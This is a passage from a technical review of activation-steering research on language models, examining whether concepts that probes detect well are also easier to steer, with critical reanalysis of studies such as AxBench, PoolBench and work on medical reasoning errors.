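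A vector that steers a model toward a concept may also lack the feature that researchers associate with that concept. Shukla tested this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* for 950 concepts and four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. If a steering vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should decompose the vector into features that include the one for that concept. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. The steering vectors may not encode the concepts, but a sparse autoencoder can also split a concept across several features, and its feature labels can be wrong.

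### What the evidence for linearity still supports

Bhattarai and Alhanai write that empirical work "overwhelmingly supports" the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt agrees that linear probes and added vectors work well, and that some directions may be truly linear, but argues that safety researchers shouldn't rely on linearity in general. They disagree less than they seem to, because most of the supporting evidence concerns hidden states that ordinary text produces and added vectors of moderate size.

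Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* that one direction captured most of the variation in sentiment across a range of tasks and models, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Hewitt's vectors are consistent with this, because hidden states can vary along a line as texts become more positive even if a much longer push along another direction makes the model write in a negative tone at one strength and do something unrelated at the next. Separability measures how hidden states vary within the range of the examples, not what happens far outside it, so it should predict steering less well as the pushes get larger.

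Steering can also keep a fixed direction but let the strength depend on the text. In November 2026, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, analysed how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often got stuck in loops. Astra had edited the small model's weights directly, without training it. Wang and colleagues show that the edit amounts to

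$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's current activations. The direction $\mathbf{d}$ came from short artificial texts with and without repetition, and worked substantially better than one built from the small model's own answers. The vector $\mathbf{q}$ determines how hard to push at each moment. When Wang and colleagues trained $\mathbf{q}$ and left $\mathbf{d}$ unchanged, the model's mathematics could improve further. At least some of what limits a fixed steering vector can therefore be its constant strength, even when its direction is good.

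## Medical errors and other entangled concepts

A fixed vector can also fail because it changes more than its target. Two concepts are entangled when their representations overlap, so that changing one changes the other. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) could detect a type of error in a model's medical reasoning but could not correct it by steering. Liu suggests that entanglement may be the reason.

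This explanation combines three claims: the error signal overlaps with computation the model needs, the overlap makes steering fail, and a better method could remove it. Each needs its own evidence, and the best evidence for the last two comes from experiments on images. In this section, strength means separability, measured by a probe's accuracy or AUROC.

### Wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right

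Liu used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times, reasoning step by step, and produced 34,532 wrong answers. Liu labelled 31% of these as overthinking, meaning the model got the question right in at least six of its ten attempts and wrote more than 200 tokens in the wrong one. Anthropic's Claude Haiku sorted the rest into knowledge deficits (wrong medical facts, 21.5% of all wrong answers), broken reasoning chains (sound facts but faulty logic, 34.5%) and unclear cases (13%).

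The name "overthinking" is misleading. More than 99% of the wrong answers were longer than 200 tokens, so the length condition excludes almost none of them. An overthinking error is in effect a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right.

Liu recorded the hidden state at the last token of each answer and trained a probe to distinguish overthinking from the other two types of error. The probe was 71.6% accurate, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "not overthinking". The abstract describes the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, but the body of the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. The probe identified only 34% of the overthinking errors, so by this measure the concept is weakly represented. A different probe separated overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

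### Correcting some answers and breaking others

Liu steered the model on 1,273 test questions in 29 configurations. The configurations used mean differences between correct and wrong answers, the probes' directions, vectors built from the end of the question, several layers at once, and combinations of up to five directions. The table shows some of them.

| Vector | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy (points) |
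|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference for the error type | 32.0% | 17.4% | −0.2 |
| The same, twice as strong | 31.1% | 16.4% | +0.2 |
| Probe for overthinking against correct | 36.0% | 15.8% | +1.5 |
| The same, twice as strong | 33.7% | 22.4% | −3.8 |
| Mean difference from the end of the question | 34.7% | 16.4% | +1.6 |
| Average of the three error directions | 28.2% | 33.7% | −12.1 |

None of the 29 configurations reliably improved accuracy, although many answers changed. In the first row, steering corrected about 11% of all answers and made about the same share wrong, because about two thirds were right before steering. Some of these changes are probably random, since the model's accuracy without steering varied between 64.0% and 67.4% across runs.

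The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points, so this vector could still have a small benefit. Liu argues that 29 results near zero practically rule out a gain of 2.5 points. But the 29 configurations used the same questions and related vectors, so they are much weaker evidence than 29 independent experiments.

There may also have been few overthinking errors to correct. Liu built the vectors from answers sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the model's word choice fairly random, but tested them at 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most likely word. At 0.1, the model got most of the overthinking questions right without the vectors. But the lower temperature can't be the whole explanation, because the mean difference lowered accuracy by 6.7 points when Liu tested 300 questions at 0.8.

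Liu also checked whether steering helped more on questions where the probe was more confident, and found a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence and the steering effect. The probe's confidence therefore can't be used to decide when to steer. But the result doesn't explain why steering fails, because random changes to the answers would also produce a correlation near zero.

### What the specificity ratio measures

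Liu's main evidence for overlap is the specificity ratio. For each of the three error types, Liu computed the mean difference $\mathbf{v}_m$ between correct answers and that type of error, then averaged the three into $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$. The ratio is the share of a vector's squared length that does not lie along this average:

$$\text{specificity}_m=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}_m-\operatorname{proj}_{\bar{\mathbf{v}}}\mathbf{v}_m\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_m\rVert^2}$$

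The ratio was 0.119, so about 88% of the squared length lies along the average. Liu describes this 88% as shared with computation the task needs, but the formula only compares error types with one another. If three vectors of equal length all have a cosine similarity of $c$ with one another, each has a ratio of $2(1-c)/3$, which is 0.12 for the average cosine of 0.820 that Liu reports. The ratio is therefore mostly another way of showing that the three types of error differ from correct answers in similar ways.

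For comparison, Liu computed a ratio of 0.999 for refusal, which the same code could steer, and suggests that the ratio might help predict steerability. But the average did not include the refusal vector. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would typically also score above 0.999, and random directions hardly steer anything. When Liu included refusal in the average, refusal scored 0.851 and overthinking scored 0.335.

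### Whether overlap explains the failed steering

Deleting the direction is a more direct test of whether the model needs it. When Liu removed the part of the hidden state along the overthinking direction at layer 16, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Removing random directions raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points on 300 of the questions. The model therefore seems to use something along the overthinking direction. However, random directions are a lenient comparison because they typically contain very little of the variation in hidden states. Removing other directions with a lot of variation would be a fairer control.

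Liu acknowledges two explanations for the loss. The error signal may share a direction with computation the model needs, or the direction may itself be part of correct reasoning. The second explanation does not require two entangled concepts.

Even if the overlap is real, something else may have made steering fail. The first token can determine whether a model refuses, but a medical answer takes hundreds of tokens to reach, and Liu accepts that one constant steering vector may be unable to repair a chain of reasoning. Poor output alignment could also explain the failure. When Liu passed the overthinking direction through the output layer, the highest-scoring tokens included "Knight" and "Engel", which are unrelated to medicine or mistakes. But poor output alignment doesn't always prevent steering. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a vector representing the task of naming a country's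 capital gave 88% accuracy when added at layer 4 of a Llama model, although the answer was among the logit lens's top ten words in only 5.6% of cases.

To test whether a more flexible method could avoid the problem, Liu trained a small neural network to compute a separate correction for each hidden state. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points ($p = 0.025$). Liu takes this as preliminary evidence that a nonlinear method can partly separate the error signal from what the model needs. But the best fixed vector gained 1.6 points, and the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

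The hidden states were more useful for deciding when not to answer. Liu trained another probe to predict whether an answer was correct. Its AUROC on the test questions was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five standard uncertainty measures. Keeping only the 60% of answers that the probe rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Asking the model to state its confidence gave a similar AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Entanglement matters less for abstaining because reading a direction doesn't change the model's computation, whereas steering along it affects everything represented along that direction.

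### Separate features with shared effects

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured overlap between concepts by its consequences. They generated sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and topic. They could also make two labels correlate, for example by including more positive sentences about science. They used these sentences to train probes and sparse autoencoders on hidden states from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They did not change the language models, so the experiment tests correlations in the data used to find concepts, not in the data used to train language models.

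The probes identified the concepts about equally well until the correlation between two labels passed 0.5, then got worse. The sparse autoencoders appeared to separate the concepts cleanly. Most features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features.

Mueller and colleagues then steered with the feature that correlated most with each label, and used probes at the last layer to measure the effect on every label. They define the selectivity of feature $i$ as

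$$\frac{|\text{effect of feature } i \text{ on its own label}|}{\text{sum of } |\text{effects of feature } i \text{ on the labels of other concepts}|}$$

A second score, independence, has the same numerator but divides by the effects that other concepts' features have on label $i$. The table shows average selectivity when the correlation between the two chosen labels was 0.1 and when it was 0.9.

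| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia-70M, 0.1 / 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.25 / 0.29 |
| Fixed number of active features (Top-K) | 0.84 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.67 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.36 |

The sum covers seven to nine labels, such as "past tense" and "science". With eight labels, a selectivity of 0.3 means the average side effect was about 40% as large as the intended effect. Selectivity was low even when the labels were nearly uncorrelated, and raising the correlation to 0.9 did not consistently lower it. Correlation between the labels therefore can't be the main cause of the side effects here.

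Steering with two features at once also had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ of 0.98 or higher), so the features didn't interfere with one another, but each one affected several concepts. This is good evidence that features can look separate when researchers read them and still be entangled when researchers steer with them. It is weaker evidence about generated text, because the outcome was a probe score.

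### Predicting spillover from distance

If overlapping representations cause side effects, concepts that are close together should affect each other most. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate each one for six emotions after every sentence. They compressed these ratings into a map and placed each emotion at the average position of the passages that scored highest on it. Steering toward sadness raised the anger ratings and lowered the happiness ratings. The correlation between distance on the map and the size of such effects was 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for six story themes.

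The themes' $p$-value of 0.01 is more consistent with 36 pairs of concepts than with 30, which suggests that the calculation included each concept's effect on itself. A concept paired with itself has a distance of zero and usually a large effect, so including these pairs would inflate the correlation. Some spillover is also expected from the meanings of the words. A sadder story is normally a less happy one, so even a perfectly precise sadness vector should lower the happiness rating.

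Across a wider range of behaviours, the similarity between steering vectors only weakly predicts side effects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering toward one behaviour changed each of 66 others in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant side effect, and similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. Bigelow and colleagues' correlations correspond to about 42% for emotions and 18% for themes, but those are for distance on the map of ratings, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

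Similarity between two concepts' vectors predicts side effects only to a limited extent, partly because it stays the same whichever concept is steered, while the side effects can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Many side effects also came from a single broad shift between elaborate and terse answers, which accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering with a vector may therefore change refusals even if the vector has low similarity to the refusal direction.

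In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) found that the best predictor of side effects in GPT-2-small was how closely other features crowded around a sparse autoencoder feature's direction. In some of the other models, other properties predicted side effects better.

### Adding a necktie without a moustache

To show that overlap causes side effects, an experiment has to change the overlap and keep everything else the same. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, did this with image models. In their collection of celebrity portraits, beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men, so the usual method finds similar directions for them. They measured the entanglement of concept $i$ by its cosine similarity with the $n-1$ other concepts:

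$$O_i = 1-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}|\cos(\mathbf{c}_i,\mathbf{c}_j)|$$

An $O_i$ of 1 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others. Erogullari and colleagues then fitted all the directions together, with a penalty for overlap. The directions became almost perpendicular, and detection remained about as accurate on average, though it got worse for some concepts, such as "young". In an image generator, the original necktie direction added moustaches and eyeglasses as well as a necktie, while the corrected one added a necktie and changed the rest of the face much less. This result comes from example pictures, not a systematic count.

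A second experiment measured the damage. Erogullari and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair, after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Suppose the timestamp, the box and blond hair have separate directions $\mathbf{t}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{h}$ in the network. The mean difference for the timestamp is then

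$$\mathbf{t}+0.4\,\mathbf{b}+\delta\,\mathbf{h}$$

where 0.4 is the difference between 50% and 10%, and $\delta$ is the corresponding difference in how common blond hair is. Removing this direction to stop the network relying on timestamps also removes some of the information about hair colour.

Accuracy on ordinary portraits fell significantly with the original direction, but with the corrected one the network did well on both ordinary portraits and portraits with added timestamps. The network and the test images were the same, so this is good evidence that the overlap caused the drop in accuracy and that correcting the direction fixed it.

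The correction changed the researchers' vector but not the network. It works if the network represents the concepts in different directions and the mixing comes from the examples. If the network used one direction for both, no vector could separate them, and researchers would have to train the network differently. Liu's experiments do not establish which case applies to medical errors.

### Parent and child concepts in mathematics

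Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found that a language model can represent a distinction that the usual vector misses. In mathematics, definitions determine how concepts are related. Every abelian group is a group, for example, so "group" is the parent concept and "abelian group" is the child. Gangloff built mean-difference vectors from texts about 201 mathematical concepts. Texts about one structure scored higher on the vectors of closely related structures, so the vectors reflected the distance between concepts.

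The concept vectors did not reflect which concept includes the other. A text about abelian groups is also about groups, but a text about groups need not be about abelian groups. Texts about the narrower concept should therefore score higher on the broader concept's vector than texts about the broader concept score on the narrower concept's vector. At the main layer of four models, this was true for only 54% to 57% of pairs, not significantly better than chance.

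The two models that Gangloff tested further did represent which objects belong to which structure. A probe distinguished true statements from near misses, such as the claim that a particular non-abelian group is abelian, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. Gangloff then built a new mean-difference vector from questions about whether an object belongs to a structure, using the hidden state at the object's name. This vector separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the original vector. Choosing better examples and a better position in the text recovered much of the distinction that the original vector had missed.

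Steering with the original vectors had little effect. In texts about a child concept, adding the parent's vector raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words in the smaller model, and a judge model did not find the texts to be more about the parent. This failure is better explained by the vectors' poor alignment with the model's output than by the overlap between parent and child. The median cosine similarity between a mathematical concept's vector and the direction that most strongly makes the model write its name was only 0.01 to 0.02, while the average for emotions was 0.06 to 0.09. Across 48 mathematical concepts, the concept's name tended to rank higher among the possible next words after steering when its vector was better aligned with that direction, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.85 in the two models.

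## AxBench and PoolBench: detection and steering on the same concepts

Most of the experiments so far used questionnaires or examined a few concepts closely. Testing whether strength predicts steering requires scoring detection and steering in the same way for many concepts. AxBench and PoolBench do this for free text. Strength here means separability, reported as the AUROC of each method's detection scores.

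### From a concept to a score

*AxBench* (2025) takes its concepts from sparse autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model labelled each autoencoder feature after reading texts that activated it, and the benchmark uses 500 of these labels for each of two layers in each model. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) gives the example "references to JSON objects and their properties in programming contexts".

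Each concept needs examples with and without it. For the JSON concept, a positive example is a response that refers to JSON objects, and a random negative is a response that doesn't. A near miss, such as code that handles data structures but never mentions JSON, tests whether a method detects JSON or only programming.

In the ten-concept version that Balasubramanian and Feizi used, each concept has 36 positives, 36 random negatives and only two to eight near misses. A method that separated the random negatives perfectly but performed at chance on the near misses would still have an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97. A method can therefore get a high detection score while detecting something much broader than the concept.

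To score steering, researchers give the model ordinary instructions and steer it toward the concept while it answers. A judge model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads fluently ($f$). The combined score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

If any of the marks is 0, the score is 0.

Suppose the instruction is to suggest three gifts for a gardener, and the steered model lists them as a JSON object with some stray brackets. The judge might give 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for a score of $3/(0.5+0.5+1)=1.5$. The score would be 0 if weaker steering produced a perfect list without any JSON, or if much stronger steering produced only brackets. The best strength lies between these two extremes. Arad and colleagues, who followed this procedure, tried 14 strengths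 from 0.4 to 100 on ten instructions per concept.

### Good detectors and good steering vectors

The table shows the main results from *AxBench*, averaged over both models and both layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
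| Sparse autoencoder feature that detects best in training | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The mean difference detected concepts best, but only slightly better than the probe and ReFT-r1, a method introduced with AxBench that trains one direction for both detection and steering. Prompting the model to include the concept steered it far better than any single direction and also beat fine-tuning on average. LoReFT, which trains a small set of edits to the hidden states, came closest to prompting, with a score of 0.741.

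A method's detection score was a poor predictor of its steering score, with a rank correlation of about 0.33 across the nine methods in the table. The clearest evidence is in the two sparse autoencoder rows, which differ only in how the researchers chose the feature. Choosing it by detection raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but barely changed the steering score. Arad and colleagues found that choosing features by their effect on the model's output works better. Features that responded to the right texts but did not promote the expected words had no visible effect when used for steering.

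A detection AUROC above 0.9 is weak evidence that the model represents a concept cleanly, because many of these concepts are easy to recognise from vocabulary alone. A classifier that only counted the words in each response, without using any hidden states, reached 0.914.

### What the average steering scores hide

A single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. If the benchmark combines the marks for each answer before averaging, the mean-difference method's average of 0.239 implies that at least three quarters of its answers scored zero. The average doesn't show whether the method fails on most concepts or works occasionally on all of them. It also doesn't distinguish answers that ignored the concept from answers that steering made incoherent.

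Some answers also score well without steering because they happen to contain the concept. In Xenos and colleagues' runs on 50 of the concepts, unsteered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models scored 0.159 to 0.169. The original benchmark used other settings, so its baseline may have been different, but a score of 0.1 or 0.2 is not enough to show that steering had an effect.

Xenos and colleagues then set minimum scores for fluency and for following instructions. Raising the minimum from 1.2 to 1.5 cut their own method's gain over the unsteered model by 119 percentage points and the mean difference's gain by 34. The gains of two methods that hardly changed the text barely fell. The gain from principal component analysis rose from 96% to 119% because the concepts that dropped out were ones it had steered badly. As the minimum rose, the number of concepts that every method could still steer acceptably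 fell from 50 to 45, 32, 11 and then 0. A comparison of methods can therefore change because the set of concepts has changed, even if no method steers any concept better.

### Training vectors to steer

The mean difference describes how two groups of hidden states differ, without taking into account how the model responds when someone adds it. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on the response itself. Their method, RePS, uses an instruction with an ordinary answer $\mathbf{y}$ and an answer $\mathbf{y}^c$ that contains the concept. While steering the model, it trains the vector to increase

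$$\frac{\beta}{|\mathbf{y}^c|}\log p(\mathbf{y}^c)-\frac{1}{|\mathbf{y}|}\log p(\mathbf{y})$$

where $|\mathbf{y}|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1 and increases when the unsteered model finds the answer with the concept much less likely than the ordinary one. Earlier training for this benchmark only raised the probability of answers with the concept. RePS also trains the same vector for suppression, by removing the part of the hidden state that points along it and rewarding the ordinary answer.

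When trained on 72 pairs per concept, RePS steered better than earlier training objectives in four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Prompting still steered better than RePS, but the gap was substantially smaller. At suppressing concepts, RePS matched the older language-modelling objective on Gemma 2 and beat it on the larger Gemma 3 models. It also withstood jailbreaks that defeated prompt-based suppression. However, vectors trained with the language-modelling objective detected concepts better than RePS vectors did.

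These gains came without any change to how the model represents the concepts. A concept that scores low with the mean difference may therefore be steered better by another method, even one that adds only a single vector. A study of whether representation strength predicts steering has to use the same method for every concept it compares.

A method that is better at detecting concepts can also be better at steering. Balasubramanian and Feizi had a language model search a database of 26 million hidden states and build a mean-difference vector from the examples it found. On ten AxBench concepts, these vectors beat sparse autoencoder features at detection and scored about ten times as high on steering. The mean difference also beat the labelled feature at both tasks in the original benchmark.

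### Seventeen concepts in longer passages

The second benchmark, *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026), includes concepts that were hard to detect. It covers 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using 37,693 passages from public datasets. Most passages are 300 to 500 tokens long, so researchers have to condense hundreds of hidden states into one, a step Agarwal calls pooling.

Agarwal compared 19 pooling rules. Some take a single token, such as the last one. Others average all tokens, the last few tokens, only the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), or the tokens that receive the most attention. One rule was identical to ordinary averaging because its grammar parser failed.

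The benchmark defines detection as the AUROC of a logistic probe on held-out passages, although the paper elsewhere lists the same overall average under the mean difference. To steer, Agarwal adds the mean difference of the pooled hidden states and has a BERT classifier, a small language model trained to recognise the concept, count the concept's tokens in the output:

$$\text{steering score}=\frac{\text{concept tokens with steering}-\text{concept tokens without}}{\text{all tokens in the steered output}}$$

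Ten extra concept tokens in a 500-token output would give a score of 0.02.

Detection scores varied widely between concepts. Averaged over models and pooling rules, they were 0.96 for planning, 0.95 for depression and code documentation, and 0.94 for bureaucratic language, but only 0.39 for causation and 0.41 for hedging, contrast and legal formality. Density of negation was also in the low-scoring group.

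The concepts ranked in roughly the same order for steering as for detection, but the steering effects were small, mostly within 0.05 of zero. The clearest positive effects were for narrative, planning and bureaucratic language, which were all easy to detect. The effect for narrative grew steadily with steering strength, while the effect for bureaucratic language soon levelled off and the effect for contrast varied erratically. Causation, contrast and the other concepts that the probe failed to detect scored near or below zero with every pooling rule Agarwal used.

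This appears to support the prediction that strongly represented concepts steer better, but the pattern is much less clear in the detailed results for Llama. These are the averages over pooling rules for six concepts.

| Concept | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Code documentation | 0.946 | −0.003 |
| Bureaucratic language | 0.944 | −0.021 |
| Academic tone | 0.933 | +0.015 |
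| Conditionality | 0.497 | 0.000 |
| Contrast | 0.443 | −0.029 |
| Causation | 0.420 | −0.013 |

The rank correlation for these six is about 0.26, and two of the three easily detected concepts had slightly negative steering scores. The steering measure has a different name in the caption of the detailed results, "signed confidence percentile", so it may not be exactly the same score.

The choice of layer could explain some of the weak steering. Agarwal used the layer where detection was best on average, which for Llama was the last of 32. Billa found that concepts can be easy to detect at layers where steering hardly works, as did Sadeghi and Becker.

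### Why some concepts failed on both tasks

For seven concepts, Agarwal made the negative examples by copying the positive passages and removing or replacing the relevant words, such as the causal connectives in a news story. For the other ten, the negatives were different passages. All five concepts that the probe failed to detect were among the seven with rewritten passages.

For several of the easy concepts, the positive and negative passages also differed greatly in subject matter. The academic passages were scientific abstracts, contrasted with Reddit posts, and the bureaucratic passages were summaries of US bills, contrasted with Yelp reviews. A probe could separate either pair by topic, such as legislation versus restaurants, without detecting tone. The benchmark may therefore show that models separate texts from different sources more easily than two versions of one passage, not that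 they represent tone better than syntax.

Agarwal describes the failed scores as near chance, but values around 0.4 are clearly below it. A likely cause is that the two versions of a passage were split between the training and test data. If the probe trains on a news story labelled "causal", it can associate the story's subject with that label. It then wrongly ranks the nearly identical version without the connectives as causal. This would push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the hidden states contained some information about causation.

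Agarwal concludes that the models' representations of these concepts are limited, because weighting tokens by their influence on the output did not help either. But the same matched passages could have distorted the results of that test too. The benchmark also rejects negatives that contain the concept's marker words, so a simple word search should separate many of the passages. The model must encode words like "because" to predict what follows them, but averaging a handful of such words with hundreds of others may dilute the signal. *AxBench* reduces this problem by using the highest token score in the response.

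The examples could therefore explain the failure on both tasks. If the mean difference for causation is mostly noise, the probe and the steering vector will both work poorly, however well the model represents causation.

### Comparing concepts and comparing methods

Agarwal mainly concludes, from comparing pooling rules, that strong detection does not imply strong steering. This is compatible with the pattern that easily detected concepts also steered better, because that pattern compares concepts rather than pooling rules. Averaging over the attention heads that best detected a concept came second in detection, yet its average steering score was near or below zero in Llama and Gemma. Weighting tokens by attention gave a similar result. Simple averaging detected slightly less well but steered more consistently.

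An invented example shows how both patterns can hold at once.

| | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Concept A, method 1 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| Concept A, method 2 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Concept B, method 1 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Concept B, method 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With either method, concept A is easier to detect and to steer than concept B. Method 1 is better at detecting both concepts, and method 2 is better at steering them. The prediction is about which concepts will respond to steering, so testing it means comparing A with B. The headline results of both benchmarks, like Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of directions, are about which vector to use, which means comparing the methods.

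The comparison of pooling rules is weak evidence because the differences are small. The best rule's average AUROC was 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the common practice of using the last token. Steering scores differed by 0.005 to 0.015, which Agarwal says is barely distinguishable from random variation in the generated text.

The winning rule divides a passage into four equal parts, averages the tokens in each part, and then averages the four results. For a 400-token passage, this is identical to averaging all the tokens, and for other long passages it is almost identical. Yet on conditionality in Llama, the rule had an AUROC of 0.492, compared with 0.416 for ordinary averaging. Either the code did not follow the written definition, or the scores are much noisier than they look.

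### Looking for the concept inside the vector

Shukla tested whether steering vectors contain the sparse autoencoder features for their concepts, using 950 concepts from AxBench and CryptoBench, a collection of security concepts. The matching feature was among a vector's top 20 for at most 0.4% of the concepts, or about four. If the dictionary had 16,384 features, a common size for this model, random guessing would find about one.

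Different types of vector failed in different ways. Vectors calculated directly from examples seemed to align with some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the output most, but were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts.

The formatting features suggest that the problem is partly in the vectors, which may encode lists or code blocks because these were more common in answers with the concept. But this can't explain the trained vectors, which steered well without the expected feature.

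The labels are probably a larger problem. In *AxBench*, the feature labelled with a concept detected it with an AUROC of only 0.695, while a feature chosen for how well it detected the concept reached 0.917. So the labelled feature is often not the one that best tracks the concept, and a vector could represent the concept well without containing that feature. A label based on the texts where a feature is active may also be a poor guide to what the feature does when amplified. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) similarly distinguishes a label for an "activation regime" from one for a "causal axis".

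The features and the search method could also be at fault. Each AxBench concept comes from a feature at a particular layer, so it may have no exact counterpart at the other layers Shukla tested. A sparse autoencoder is also trained on hidden states, not on differences between them, and can't give a feature a negative weight. If a concept is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular features, its vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each.

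Some steering vectors contain recognisable features. The post *symbol concept dissociation in sae steering* analysed a direction for neuroticism and found 11 concept-related features among its 32 largest components. The features that most strongly tracked a numerical value for the trait were not among these 32 and had a median rank of 7,695. A vector rebuilt from the 32 largest components had a steering slope of 2.08, compared with 0.88 for eight components and 1.09 for 128. This is only one trait, but it shows that a low recovery rate isn't inevitable and that a feature can track a quantity well while contributing little to the vector that changes the behaviour.

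Shukla's result is strong evidence against using a feature's label to identify what a steering vector contains, but much weaker evidence that the vectors don't represent their concepts.

### The missing correlation

The most direct test of the prediction would be to correlate detection and steering scores across AxBench's concepts, separately for each method. Neither benchmark's paper appears to report this correlation. Agarwal plots steering against detection for each concept but gives no correlation coefficient, and attributes the weak positive relationship mostly to the easy concepts.

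Billa comes closest, but correlated steering with output alignment rather than with detection. The correlations were 0.86 to 0.91 for the largest steering effect. For steering efficiency, which relates the effect to the collateral damage, they were 0.63 to 0.65 in the three models tested. A concept's output alignment therefore seems to predict the largest steering effect better than it predicts steering efficiency.

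Calculating the missing correlation from AxBench's existing scores might not settle the question. AxBench's concepts, like Shafran and Geva's, began as sparse autoencoder features, so weakly represented ones may be missing. The mean difference also has an average AUROC of 0.94, which leaves little room for concepts to differ. A real relationship could look weak over such a narrow range, especially when each concept's steering score comes from only a few answers. PoolBench has a much wider range, but a concept's difficulty there is confounded with how its negatives were made.

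A better test would use matched near misses for every concept, keep both versions of a passage in the same part of the data, and measure detection along the vector used for steering. It would also subtract each concept's unsteered score, since concepts that often appear in ordinary answers score higher even without steering.

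## Formatting, personas and topics: which kinds of concept steer easily

Many of AxBench's concepts are too specific to fit an ordinary request. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, give the example of "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems". They wrote 150 concepts instead, from emojis to the persona of a lawyer, to compare kinds of concept. They didn't measure how cleanly the models represent each one. Only one experiment on steering vectors in this section measured the strength of a concept's representation, and it used directional agreement as the measure.

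### 150 concepts at three levels

Fan and colleagues' dataset, ASTEER, has 50 low-level concepts about surface form (such as uppercase or a JSON object), 50 mid-level ones about discourse (such as sarcasm, a warning or a clarifying question) and 50 high-level ones about personas, topics and the framing of the whole answer. They steered three small models toward every concept on 50 everyday instructions, using mean differences at 45 strengths and probe directions at 18 strengths. This produced 1.4 million texts.

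GPT-5-nano labelled each text as under-steered (fluent but lacking the concept), successful (containing the concept and still answering the instruction) or over-steered (no longer answering the instruction). Human annotators mostly agreed with these labels (Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.83). Fan and colleagues excluded every pair of instruction and concept for which the model succeeded without steering. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with the mean difference first and the probe direction second.

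| Model | Surface form | Discourse | Personas and topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 / 7 | 24 / 13 | 23 / 13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 / 15 | 30 / 30 | 27 / 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 / 10 | 21 / 25 | 20 / 22 |

Surface form ranked last in all six comparisons, and discourse ranked slightly above personas and topics. Fan and colleagues conclude that linear steering vectors capture surface attributes less well than more abstract ones.

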